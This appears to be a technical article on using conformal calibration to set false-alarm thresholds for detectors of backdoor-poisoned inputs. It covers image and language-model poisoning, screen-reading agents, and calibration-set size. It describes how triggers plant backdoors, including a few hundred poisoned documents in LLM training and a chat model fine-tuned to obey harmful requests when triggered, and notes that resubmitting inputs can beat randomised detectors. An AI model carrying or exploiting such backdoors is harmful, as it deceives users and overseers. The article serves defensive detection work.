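# Conformal calibration for detecting poisoned inputs: false-positive control and the size of the clean calibration set

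## Why a backdoor detector needs a calibrated threshold

Conformal calibration is a statistical method that uses the scores of examples the defender knows are clean to set the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm. It limits, on average, the share of clean inputs that set off the alarm. Researchers now use it against backdoors in machine-learning models. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that stays hidden until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. An input that carries a trigger is called a poisoned input, whether it is in a training set or is given to a model already in use.

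### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned inputs

The standard image example is *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a classifier of US traffic signs. They added a small yellow square to some of the training pictures of stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. Then they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On clean pictures, the classifier's accuracy averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for one trained without poisoned data, so a buyer who tested it on clean pictures would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. The backdoor also survived partial retraining. After Gu and colleagues adapted the classifier to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger.

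With text, the trigger can be a phrase. A poisoned document might start with ordinary prose, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A model that trains on enough of these documents learns to produce gibberish after the phrase and to write normally otherwise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor at every size, while 100 did not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

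That result makes poisoning a practical worry. Large models train on text from the public web, where outsiders can plant documents. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which is an enormous volume for a large model. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays flat, a bigger training set gives the defender no extra protection. The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so a flat count for larger models is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a mild outcome, because they could measure it during training. In separate experiments, they fine-tuned an existing chat model so that it complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them when it was absent.

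### Two places to screen

A defender can look for poisoned inputs among the queries that reach a deployed model one at a time, or in a training set before training the final model on it.

Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, describe a defender who runs a deployed model. The defender can send the model any input and read its internal representation of that input, but cannot change the model or see its training data. By default, the defender also has 1,000 clean examples. One poisoned query in their illustration is a short film review with the stray tokens "mn" and "ak" inserted. More recently, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, built a detector for agents that operate a phone or computer by reading the screen and clicking. It checks each step before the agent carries it out and refers suspicious steps to a person. They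 set its threshold using only clean steps, with a target of flagging at most 1% of clean steps.

In the training-set setting, the defender wants to remove poisoned examples from an untrusted dataset. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, first train a preliminary model on the whole dataset, including the poisoned examples. They then add random noise to each example several times and measure how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger tends to keep the prediction stable, so the defender removes examples whose predictions barely change before training the final model. The method depends on the preliminary model having learned the backdoor, which Lin and colleagues assume. Their threshold also comes from a small set of clean examples.

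Xian and colleagues point out that a defender cleaning a training set already has the poisoned examples, mixed in with the clean ones, and can compare them all with one another. The operator of a deployed model has to judge the next query without ever having seen an attack. Both defenders calculate the threshold the same way, but a false alarm makes the first discard a good example and the second delay a legitimate request.

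### From a score to an alarm

Most detectors of this kind reduce each input to a single number, its suspicion score. Some published scores are higher for suspicious inputs and others are lower, so we reverse the sign where necessary to make a higher score always mean a more suspicious input.

STRIP, an early detector for images (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), blends the incoming image separately with each of 100 clean images and passes every blend through the classifier. In the paper's example, the input is a handwritten 8. When the 8 is clean, the predicted digit varies with the image blended into it. When the 8 has a small square in its corner, the classifier labels every blend as 7, the attacker's target. The square is a trigger that the researchers planted using 600 poisoned digits in a training set of 50,000.

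The entropy of the classifier's output measures how uncertain the classifier is about a blend. It is −Σ y log₂ y, where y runs over the probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes. It is zero when all the probability falls on one class, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Gao and colleagues average the entropy over the blends to get H. A trigger that keeps the classifier certain through every blend pushes H towards zero, so −H can serve as the suspicion score. This score is never positive, and values closer to zero are more suspicious.

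The scale of a backdoor detector's scores depends on the model and the data, so the threshold has to be calibrated for each pair. For handwritten digits, Gao and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate at −0.026, so an image scoring −0.1 would pass. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the threshold at the same rate was −0.28, and the same score would raise an alarm. For another classifier of the same photographs, which carried a different backdoor, the threshold was −0.38. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) note in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that outlier detection algorithms generally give scores without a particular threshold that would limit false alarms.

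Two rates describe what a threshold does. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of poisoned inputs that it flags. Gao and colleagues scored 2,000 clean digits and 2,000 digits with the square trigger, and their percentages at three thresholds translate into these counts:

| Threshold on −H | Clean digits flagged | Clean digits passed | Poisoned digits flagged | Poisoned digits missed | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
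|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.058 | 60 | 1,940 | 1,985 | 15 | 3% | 99.25% |
| −0.046 | 40 | 1,960 | 1,978 | 22 | 2% | 98.9% |
| −0.026 | 20 | 1,980 | 1,963 | 37 | 1% | 98.15% |

Moving the threshold from the value in the top row to the one in the bottom row flags 40 fewer clean digits but misses 22 more poisoned ones. No setting improves both rates unless the detector separates the two groups completely. STRIP did separate them on the colour photographs. With one trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029 and the highest of any poisoned image was below 0.00000001, so any threshold between them would have separated the two groups perfectly. But Gao and colleagues could see that gap only because they had made the poisoned images themselves.

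The clean counts in the table were calculated from false-positive rates that Gao and colleagues chose in advance, not by counting alarms. To turn a chosen rate into a threshold, they fitted a normal distribution (the bell curve) to the entropies of clean inputs and read off the matching percentile. For a rate of 0.05% on the digits, this gave a negative threshold. Entropy cannot be negative, so the detector would never have raised an alarm. The method fails there because the curve's tail extends below zero, and the threshold for a low false-positive rate depends on that tail. Conformal calibration makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and uses only the rank of a new score among the clean ones.

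### What the defender can calibrate

Xian and colleagues define the defender's aim as maximising the detection rate while keeping the false-positive rate at or below a target rate α. The defender has some clean inputs for measuring the false-positive rate, although collecting them and making sure they are clean is harder than it sounds. The defender has no poisoned inputs for measuring the detection rate, because the attacker chooses the trigger, which may have any shape, size or position, and keeps it secret.

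Clean scores are enough to bound the false-positive rate, but Xian and colleagues observe that nothing can be proved about the detection rate without some assumption about the distribution of poisoned inputs. Their test therefore checks only whether an input looks like a draw from the clean distribution. A flagged input is unusual for clean data, but not necessarily poisoned.

A threshold can hold false positives near 1% even when the detector's score misses most attacks. Kou and colleagues later tested STRIP on their screen-reading agents against five families of triggers. On one family, an icon pasted in a fixed corner of the screen, it detected 93.7% of the triggered steps with a measured false-positive rate of 1.1%. On the other four, it detected at most 16.9%.

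A detector that screens training data can partly get around the lack of poisoned examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, screen the image-caption pairs on which a model learns to match pictures with text. In the attacks they consider, the attacker adds a trigger to a picture and replaces its caption with a stock sentence about the target, such as "An image of cat". Their detector, CASCADE, first picks out the pairs whose captions fit their pictures worst and treats them as a reference set of poisoned examples. It then compares the caption of each doubtful pair with the captions in that set, and clears the pair only if its caption is sufficiently different. This controls the chance of clearing a poisoned pair by mistake, whereas the usual calibration controls the chance of flagging a clean input.

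The control holds if the poisoned pairs among the doubtful ones resemble those in the reference set, in the sense defined in the next part of this section. This is a strong assumption, because the reference pairs were chosen as the most extreme in the data, and any poison left among the doubtful pairs is by construction less extreme. It is more plausible because the second comparison uses only the wording of captions, and an attacker who fills in templates will produce similar wording throughout. In experiments by Chen and colleagues with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, catching every poisoned pair meant flagging 5.79% of the clean ones on average. They could calculate that figure because they knew which pairs were poisoned. A defender would not know this, and the operator of a deployed model has no known poisoned inputs to draw on before the first attack.

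### Exchangeability

The scores of the clean examples in the calibration set determine the threshold. A bound on false positives among later clean inputs requires that the calibration examples and a new clean input be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

When a detector assigns suspicion scores to 99 clean calibration inputs and one new clean input, the new input has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest and a 5 in 100 chance of being among the five highest. This assumes that the 100 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and that no two scores are equal. It doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores or on how good the detector is. An alarm that sounds only when a new score exceeds all 99 calibration scores will therefore sound for a clean input 1% of the time, averaged over random draws of the calibration set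 and the new input.

Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, define exchangeability to mean that, for any collection of N values, all N! orderings are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this definition, but the argument doesn't require independence. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, include the example of sampling from a finite set without replacement, as in dealing cards. Each card dealt changes the odds for the next, so the draws are not independent, yet every order of the cards is equally likely. For the same reason, a defender can shuffle one pool of clean data, set part of it aside for calibration and treat the rest as exchangeable with it. The assumption fails when new inputs come from a different distribution. If every calibration photograph was taken in daytime and the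 camera now works at night, clean night photographs may take up many of the top ranks.

Conformal prediction was first developed to attach a stated error rate to predictions. For an error rate of 5%, for example, it returns a set of possible labels that contains the true one with at least 95% probability. Bates and colleagues use the same ranking argument to test for outliers. They compare a new input's score with the scores of a clean reference set, and treat a score that ranks too high as evidence that the input came from a different distribution.

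## Setting the threshold from clean scores

The ranking argument leads to a short procedure called split conformal calibration. It is called "split" because it keeps the clean examples that set the threshold separate from any used to build the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Papadopoulos and co-authors with introducing the procedure in 2002.

### The procedure

To calibrate a detector to a target rate α with n clean examples, the defender takes five steps:

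1. Fix the suspicion score. Everything it depends on, such as a fitted model or a set of reference images, stays the same from here on.
2. Compute the scores of n clean examples that played no part in step 1.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take as the threshold the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Flag a new input only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

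Suppose a detector gives 19 clean examples these scores, already sorted:

0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.42, 0.44, 0.49, 0.53, 0.58, 0.66, 0.81

For α = 5%, k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the highest score, 0.81. A new input that scores 0.90 raises an alarm, while inputs that score 0.70 or exactly 0.81 pass. For α = 10%, k = 18 and the threshold falls to 0.66, so the input that scored 0.70 now raises an alarm.

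The n + 1 in step 4 matters most when clean examples are few. With 20 examples and α = 5%, step 4 gives k = ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, so the threshold is the highest calibration score, and a new clean input exceeds it 1/21 = 4.8% of the time. Choosing the 19th score would leave exactly one calibration score in 20 above the threshold, but a new clean input would exceed it whenever it ranked in the top two of the 21 scores, which happens 2/21 = 9.5% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues express the correction as a stricter limit on the share of calibration scores above the threshold, which may be at most α − (1 − α)/n. For 20 examples this limit is 0.25%, so no scores may lie above the threshold. For 1,000 examples it is 4.905%, which allows 49 scores above the threshold instead of the 50 allowed without the correction.

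### The same rule as a p-value

An equivalent rule uses the conformal p-value of the new input. The defender counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new score s, adds one, and divides by n + 1:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α. In the example, no calibration score reaches 0.90, so p = 1/20 = 5% and the detector flags the input. For the input that scores 0.70, one calibration score is higher, so p = 2/20 = 10%. The detector passes this input at α = 5% and flags it at α = 10%, as before.

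The two rules always agree. Let b be the number of calibration scores strictly below s. The other n − b scores are at least as high as s, so p = (n + 1 − b)/(n + 1) = 1 − b/(n + 1). This is at most α exactly when b ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α), which is the same as b ≥ k because b is a whole number. At least k calibration scores lie below s exactly when s is above the kth lowest calibration score, which is the threshold.

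The added one stands for the new input itself. Without it, an input that scored above all 19 calibration inputs would have p = 0, and the detector would flag it at any target rate, even though a clean input scores that high one time in 20.

A p-value puts all detectors on one scale. For a 1% false-positive target, the limit on p is always 1%, whereas Gao and colleagues needed a different threshold for each classifier. A p-value of 2% means that a clean input would rank this high at most 2% of the time. It does not mean that the input has a 2% probability of being clean. That probability also depends on how common poisoned inputs are and how they score, and the calibration set contains no information about either.

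### Why the bound holds

Suppose that the n calibration examples and a new clean input are exchangeable. The defender applies the same fixed function to each of them, so their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to take each of the n + 1 positions in the combined order. It lies above the threshold when it takes one of the positions from k + 1 to n + 1. There are n + 1 − k of these, so

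false-positive rate = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1),

where the last brackets mean rounding down. Rounding down never increases a number, so the rate is at most α. It also takes away less than one, so the rate is more than α − 1/(n + 1). With 999 clean examples, the rate is therefore within 0.1 percentage points of the target.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) state both bounds for outlier detectors in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. Only the lower bound requires a continuous score distribution, which rules out ties. Both bounds hold on average over calibration sets, so the false-positive rate for a particular set can be higher or lower.

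The upper bound still holds when scores are tied. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026), a paper on optimisation under uncertainty, proves this by attaching an independent random number to each of the n + 1 scores and using these numbers to order equal scores. Each score then has its own position, and the new score is again equally likely to take any of them. If the new score is strictly above the threshold, at least k calibration scores are strictly lower, so it ranks above all of them whatever the random numbers are. It must therefore hold one of the top n + 1 − k positions, which happens with probability at most α. The defender does not have to draw the random numbers, which are used only in the proof.

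### The smallest usable calibration set

Step 4 produces a threshold only if k is at most n, because there is no score beyond the nth. The condition (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n rearranges to α(n + 1) ≥ 1, or n ≥ 1/α − 1:

| Target rate α | Smallest usable n |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

With 98 clean examples and a target of 1%, k = ⌈99 × 0.99⌉ = 99, one more than the number of scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the threshold to infinity in such cases. The detector then never raises an alarm, so it meets the false-positive bound but detects no poisoned inputs. Using p-values leads to the same result, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/99, or about 1.01%, which is just above the target.

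A defender who is short of clean examples could use the highest calibration score as the threshold. The detector still works, but its average false-positive rate is 1/(n + 1), which is higher than the target, where n is the number of clean examples used to set the threshold. Kou and colleagues met this limit when they tried their screen-reading detector with only 100 clean steps. Their method uses half of the steps for an intermediate stage and half for the final threshold, so the lowest rate they could certify was 1/51, or about 2%.

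With the smallest allowable calibration set, the threshold is the highest clean score, so a single unusual example determines it. For a 1% false-positive target, the threshold is the second highest score with 199 examples and the tenth highest with 999.

### Rounding

At most α(n + 1) positions in the combined order may trigger an alarm. This number is often not whole, and it must be rounded down for the bound to hold. With 100 clean examples and a target of 5%, it is 5.05. Rounding down gives a false-positive rate of 5/101, just under the target, while rounding up gives 6/101, which is above it. Step 4 rounds k up, which is equivalent to rounding α(n + 1) down.

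The effect is larger at low target rates, where one position is a larger share of the total. These are the average rates for scores without ties:

| Target rate α | n | α(n + 1) | Rate when rounding down | Rate when rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 5 | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 5% | 100 | 5.05 | 4.95% | 5.94% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.01 | 0.99% | 1.98% |
| 1% | 198 | 1.99 | 0.50% | 1.01% |
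| 1% | 199 | 2 | 1.00% | 1.00% |

With 100 examples and a 1% target, rounding up makes the false-positive rate nearly double the target. Rounding down keeps the rate within the target but can leave half of the permitted rate unused, so the threshold is higher than necessary and the detector misses more attacks. For example, with 198 examples the detector flags 0.50% of clean inputs, while with 199 it flags 1.00%.

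RPP, Lin and colleagues' detector for training sets, treats low scores as suspicious and removes an example if its score is at or below the ⌈α(n + 1)⌉th lowest calibration score. Their main experiments use n = 100 and α = 5%, so rounding up makes the threshold the sixth lowest score. Without ties, a clean example exchangeable with the calibration set is removed with probability 6/101, or 5.94%. One of their theorems allows for this excess over α by bounding the rate at α + 1/(n + 1), which is 5.99% here. They state the bound for any given calibration set, but the rank argument supports it only on average over calibration sets. Another of their theorems implies a rate of at most α − 1/(n + 1), or 4.01%, which contradicts the 5.94% that follows from the rank argument.

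The problem disappears when α(n + 1) is a whole number. For a 5% target, suitable sizes are 19, 39, 59 and so on, and for a 1% target they are 99, 199, 299 and so on. A defender with 100 clean examples and a 5% target can leave out one example, calibrate on the other 99 and get exactly 5%. The defender has to choose that example at random, because dropping the one with the highest score would lower the threshold and raise the false-positive rate.

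### Ties and scores with few values

When scores are tied, the false-positive rate stays at or below the target, but it can fall far below. For example, a detector might make ten noisy copies of each input and use the number that keep the original prediction as its score. If 8 of 99 clean calibration examples score 10, the threshold for α = 5% is the 95th-lowest score, which is 10. No input can score higher, so the detector never raises an alarm, even if every poisoned input scores 10. Two of the detectors that Kou and colleagues tested failed in this way.

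Flagging inputs at the threshold as well as above it would not solve the problem, because it would flag every clean input that scores 10, and the calibration set suggests that about 8% of clean inputs do. A score of 10 has a p-value of (1 + 8)/100 = 9%, so the detector can flag that score only if the target false-positive rate is at least 9%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, even with ties, the false-positive rate is at least α − 1/(n + 1) − ε, where ε is the probability that the new clean score equals at least one calibration score. With only 11 possible scores, ε is close to one and the bound is uninformative. A sharper version, which they leave as an exercise, replaces the last two terms with the average share of the n + 1 scores that are tied at the threshold, so ties elsewhere do not lower the bound.

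The detector of Kou and colleagues first measures how unusual the model's internal state is, and gives a score of minus infinity to any step that looks ordinary. About 95% of clean steps receive this score. For a 1% false-positive target, the threshold falls among the remaining 5%, whose scores differ, so the tie at minus infinity does not affect it. For a 10% target, the threshold would itself be minus infinity, and the detector would flag only the 5% of clean steps with a finite score, half of what the target allows.

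Where many scores are tied at the threshold, the defender can break the ties at random. One way, which Bashari and colleagues mention, is to add a little random noise to the scores. Applied to calibration and new scores alike, noise smaller than the gap between neighbouring values reorders only the tied ones. Another way is to randomise the p-value. Let A be the number of calibration scores strictly above the new score, E the number equal to it, and U a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The randomised p-value is

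p = (A + (E + 1)U) / (n + 1)

Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, show that for a clean input this value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with or without ties. The average false-positive rate is then exactly α, so the formula also removes the loss from rounding. In the example with ten noisy copies, an input that scores 10 has A = 0 and E = 8, so p = 9U/100. This is at most 5% when U is at most 5/9, so the detector now flags 56% of the inputs that score 10, whether clean or poisoned.

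That is better than never raising an alarm, but the result depends partly on a random draw. An attacker who can submit the same poisoned input twice gets two draws, and at least one attempt passes 69% of the time. The defender can prevent this for exact repeats by storing the draw for each input and reusing it. A finer score is preferable where one is available. For example, averaging the predicted probabilities over the ten copies would separate inputs that the count leaves tied, using information about the inputs instead of a random draw.

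Randomising also allows alarms when the calibration set is smaller than the minimum size. With 49 clean examples, the ordinary p-value cannot fall below 2%. An input that scores higher than all 49 has a randomised p-value of U/50, which is at most 1% half the time. At a 1% target, the detection rate therefore cannot exceed 50%, even if every poisoned input scores higher than every clean one. Deng and Fu conclude that randomising does not generally replace a larger calibration sample.

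Deng and Fu prove that randomisation can break the guarantee even for a single clean input if, when several inputs arrive together, the smallest random draws go to the inputs with the highest scores. The clean input's draw then depends on its score. They also examine a variant that draws p uniformly between its ordinary value and the next lower value that the calibration set allows. In an example with three calibration scores and three possible score values, a clean input has p ≤ 75% with probability 76.3%, slightly more than the 75% that a valid p-value permits.

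### Why the fitting data cannot set the threshold

Many detectors learn what ordinary inputs look like from clean examples. Those examples tend to score lower than new clean inputs because the detector has adapted to them. They are therefore not exchangeable with new inputs, and a threshold based on their scores is too low.

The failure is easiest to see in a detector that stores clean examples and scores each input by its distance to the nearest stored one. If the defender calibrates on the stored examples, every score is zero because each example is at distance zero from itself. The threshold is then also zero, and the detector flags every new clean input that is not an exact copy of a stored example.

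The error can be serious even when the fitting consists only of taking an average. Suppose that each clean input has 1,000 independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. The detector averages 100 clean examples and scores each input by its squared distance from that average. Each of the 100 examples pulls the average slightly towards itself, so its expected score is 1,000 × (1 − 1/100) = 990. A new clean input was not included in the average, so its expected score is 1,000 × (1 + 1/100) = 1,010. This difference of 20 matters because the standard deviation of the scores is only about 45. A threshold that 5% of the fitted examples exceed is near 1,064, and about 12% of new clean inputs exceed it.

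One part of Kou and colleagues' detector measures how far the model's internal state is from the average clean state, scaled by how much clean states vary in each direction. The internal state has 2,048 dimensions, and they had fewer fitting examples than that. With so few examples, the scaling adapts to the sample so closely that every fitting example is at the same distance from the average. The fitting set therefore doesn't show how the distance varies among new clean steps, so the threshold has to come from other examples.

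Choosing between detectors also counts as fitting. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe calibrating two models on the same examples and keeping the one with the smaller errors on them. The guarantee no longer holds for the chosen model, because the calibration scores influenced the choice. A defender who tried several scoring functions and kept the one with the most convenient threshold would lose the guarantee for the same reason. Either choice keeps the guarantee if it is made on data separate from the calibration set.

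The procedure must treat calibration examples and new clean inputs alike. Full conformal prediction, an older form of the method, does this without splitting the data. It fits the score on the calibration examples and the new input together, ignoring their order, so they all influence the score equally. A deployed detector would have to refit the score for every query, which is usually too slow.

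One weakness of RPP is that its preliminary model trains on the examples under inspection but not on the clean calibration examples. If the model's predictions are steadier on examples it trained on, clean examples in the dataset will look more suspicious than those in the calibration set, and the false-positive rate can exceed its bound. A defender could remove this difference by also training the preliminary model on the calibration examples, which may be practical when the data under inspection is a training set.

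### Dividing a clean budget

Each clean example can be used to fit the score or to calibrate the threshold, but not both. Using more examples for fitting usually improves the score and so raises the detection rate, while using more for calibration allows a lower target false-positive rate and makes the threshold less dependent on a few unusual scores. Bates and colleagues split the clean data in half to simplify the notation, but the guarantee does not require equal parts. It holds if the calibration examples and new clean inputs are exchangeable given the fitting examples, as they are after a random split if the new inputs come from the same source as the clean data.

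How many clean examples to use for fitting depends on the detector. Some detectors, such as RPP, need none, so all the clean examples can go to calibration. STRIP does no fitting in the usual sense, but it blends every input with 100 clean images. These images should not also be used for calibration, because each would then be blended with itself, which leaves it unchanged and would not happen to a new input.

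A detector with several stages may need its clean data split into more than two parts. Kou and colleagues use about 38% of their clean steps to estimate the average state and its variation, 20% to set an intermediate threshold and learn how their measurements normally behave, and 19% to set the final threshold. They keep the remaining 23% for testing. They also divide the data by app, so that no app contributes to both fitting and calibration. Screens from one app resemble each other, so a calibration step from an app used in fitting could score lower than a step from a new app.

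A practical approach is to choose the target false-positive rate first, then reserve a calibration set of suitable size and use the remaining clean examples for fitting. With the 1,000 clean examples that Xian and colleagues assume and a target of 1%, the defender could use 499 for calibration and 501 for fitting, and the threshold would be the fifth highest calibration score. With a target of 0.1%, calibration needs 999 examples, which leaves one for fitting.

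## How far the false-positive rate strays with few clean examples

If no scores are tied, a defender who calibrates on 499 clean examples with a target of 1% gets a false-positive rate of exactly 1% on average over all the calibration sets they might have drawn. In practice, the defender draws one set and applies the threshold computed from it to every later input. If that set happens to contain too few high-scoring examples, the threshold is too low, and the detector raises too many false alarms for as long as the threshold stays in use. In this example, one defender in 20 has a true rate above 1.8%, and one in 20 has a rate below 0.4%.

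### An average over calibration sets

The bound α is therefore a "marginal" guarantee, meaning that it limits the false-positive rate on average over calibration sets. A "calibration-conditional" guarantee would limit the rate for the particular set the defender drew.

Bates and colleagues describe a company that acquires an expensive set of clean examples and builds one outlier detector from it. The average guarantee means that such detectors work on average across companies with different data sets, but the company learns very little from it about its own detector. The guarantee is more useful to a firm that calibrates separate detectors for hundreds of customers, each on that customer's own examples. The firm's overall false-positive rate will be close to the target, even though some customers get far more false alarms than others.

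Screening more inputs does not average out the error in the false-positive rate, because every input is compared with the same threshold. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) shows how the false alarms depend on one another. With 100 calibration examples and a target of 1%, the detector flags the first clean input with probability 1/101, or 0.99%. If it does, the probability for the next clean input rises to 2/102, or 1.96%, and after two false alarms in a row it is 3/103, or 2.91%. The probability rises because each false alarm is evidence that the fixed threshold was set too low.

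### The distribution of the true rate

Let R be the true false-positive rate of a threshold, meaning the share of all possible clean inputs that score above it. R depends on the calibration set, so it varies from one defender to the next. If the clean scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the distribution of R follows in four steps:

1. Replace each clean score by the share of clean inputs that score higher. A score at the edge of the top 3% becomes 0.03.
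2. For a random clean input, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because exactly 3% of clean inputs are in the top 3%, and likewise for any other percentage. This is true whatever the original distribution of scores.
3. The threshold is the ℓth highest calibration score, where ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. High scores have become small numbers, so R is the ℓth smallest of n independent uniform numbers.
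4. R is greater than x exactly when fewer than ℓ of the n numbers are at or below x. Each number is at or below x with probability x, so

P(R > x) = Σ C(n, j) xʲ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to ℓ − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.

This is the upper tail of a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ. Its density is proportional to xˡ⁻¹(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˡ, writing l for ℓ in the exponents. Its mean and variance are

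mean = ℓ/(n + 1)

variance = ℓ(n + 1 − ℓ) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

The mean equals the average false-positive rate from the ranking argument. When α(n + 1) is a whole number, the mean is α and the variance simplifies to α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the binomial form in step 4 for conformal prediction and noted that it follows from work on tolerance regions by Wilks and Tukey in the 1940s. A tolerance region is a range computed from a sample that is very likely to contain a stated share of the population. Bates and colleagues give the Beta form for outlier detectors.

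Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if scores can be tied, the Beta distribution still gives an upper bound on the chance that the false-positive rate exceeds any given value.

### The case where the highest score is the threshold

When ℓ = 1, the threshold is the highest calibration score and the sum has a single term:

P(R > x) = (1 − x)ⁿ.

With 100 clean examples and a target of 1%, the chance that the true false-positive rate is above the target is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that it is more than twice the target is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and for more than three times the target it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

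Most defenders in this position have a rate below 1%, and the median is 0.69%. A minority with much higher rates bring the average up to 0.99%. If each defender screens 10,000 clean inputs a day, they average 99 false alarms a day, but one in 20 gets more than 295 and one in 20 gets about five or fewer. Defenders in the last group have a higher threshold than intended, so their detectors may miss attacks that the intended threshold would have caught.

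### The spread at different sizes

The table gives the standard deviation of the true false-positive rate across calibration sets and the range that contains the middle 90% of those rates. One calibration set in 20 gives a rate below the range, and one in 20 gives a rate above it.

| n | Standard deviation, α = 5% | Middle 90%, α = 5% | Standard deviation, α = 1% | Middle 90%, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
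| 100 | 2.15 points | 2.0% to 8.9% | 0.98 points | 0.05% to 2.95% |
| 200 | 1.53 points | 2.7% to 7.7% | 0.70 points | 0.18% to 2.35% |
| 400 | 1.09 points | 3.3% to 6.9% | 0.50 points | 0.34% to 1.93% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 points | 3.9% to 6.2% | 0.31 points | 0.54% to 1.57% |
| 10,000 | 0.22 points | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.10 points | 0.84% to 1.17% |

Quadrupling the number of clean examples halves the standard deviation of the false-positive rate, so going from 100 examples to 400 reduces it by more percentage points than going from 400 to 10,000.

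The false-positive rate can stray further with smaller sets. In an example from Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, with 30 examples and a target of 10%, the true rate is above 15% with probability 0.15 and above 20% with probability 0.04. Engineers who predict stresses on an aircraft have the same problem when they want a separate error estimate for each region but have few data for some regions. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that the average guarantee is much less relevant for sets this small, because the result for a single set can be far from the average.

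Lin and colleagues state a 5.99% bound on the false-positive rate for RPP, but the true rate can exceed it for a single calibration set. With 100 examples and the sixth most suspicious score as the threshold, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 6 and 95 if no scores are tied. It is above 5.99% for 44% of calibration sets, and above 10% for about one in 20.

Defenders should plan the size of a calibration set with the exact distribution, not the simpler bound often given beside it. Under that bound, the probability that the true rate exceeds the target by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²). The bound does not depend on α, and Vovk calls it somewhat crude. With 400 examples and a target of 1%, the bound on the chance of a rate above 2% is 92%, while the actual chance is 4%. Lowering the bound to 5% would require about 15,000 examples.

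### What a test on clean data would show

Vovk tested the theory on the Spambase collection of 4,601 e-mails labelled as spam or legitimate. In each of eight runs, Vovk shuffled the e-mails, fitted a classifier on 2,602 of them, calibrated on 999 and tested on the remaining 1,000. The procedure returned a set of possible labels for each test e-mail and made an error if the set left out the true label. The target error rate was 5%, and the measured rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and averaged 5.75%.

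Part of this variation comes from the test and not from the threshold. Even if the true rate were exactly 5%, the number of errors among 1,000 e-mails would vary by chance. Marques F. derives the exact distribution of the rate that a defender observes in a batch of m clean inputs. Its variance, when α(n + 1) is a whole number, is

α(1 − α)(n + m + 1) / (m(n + 2)).

With 999 calibration examples and 1,000 test examples, the measured false-positive rate has a standard deviation of 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for the true rate. The highest of Vovk's eight results is still 2.8 standard deviations above the target, which is unusual. Vovk notes that other random seeds usually gave fewer errors.

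The same formula applies when a defender cleans a training set that contains m clean examples. If m is much larger than n, the variance is almost the same as that of the Beta distribution. With n = 100 calibration examples and m = 50,000 clean training examples, the two variances differ by about 0.2%.

### The relative spread

Half a percentage point matters little when the target is 10% and a great deal when it is 1%. For low targets, a more useful measure is the relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

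√((n + 1 − ℓ) / (ℓ(n + 2))) ≈ 1/√ℓ ≈ 1/√(nα).

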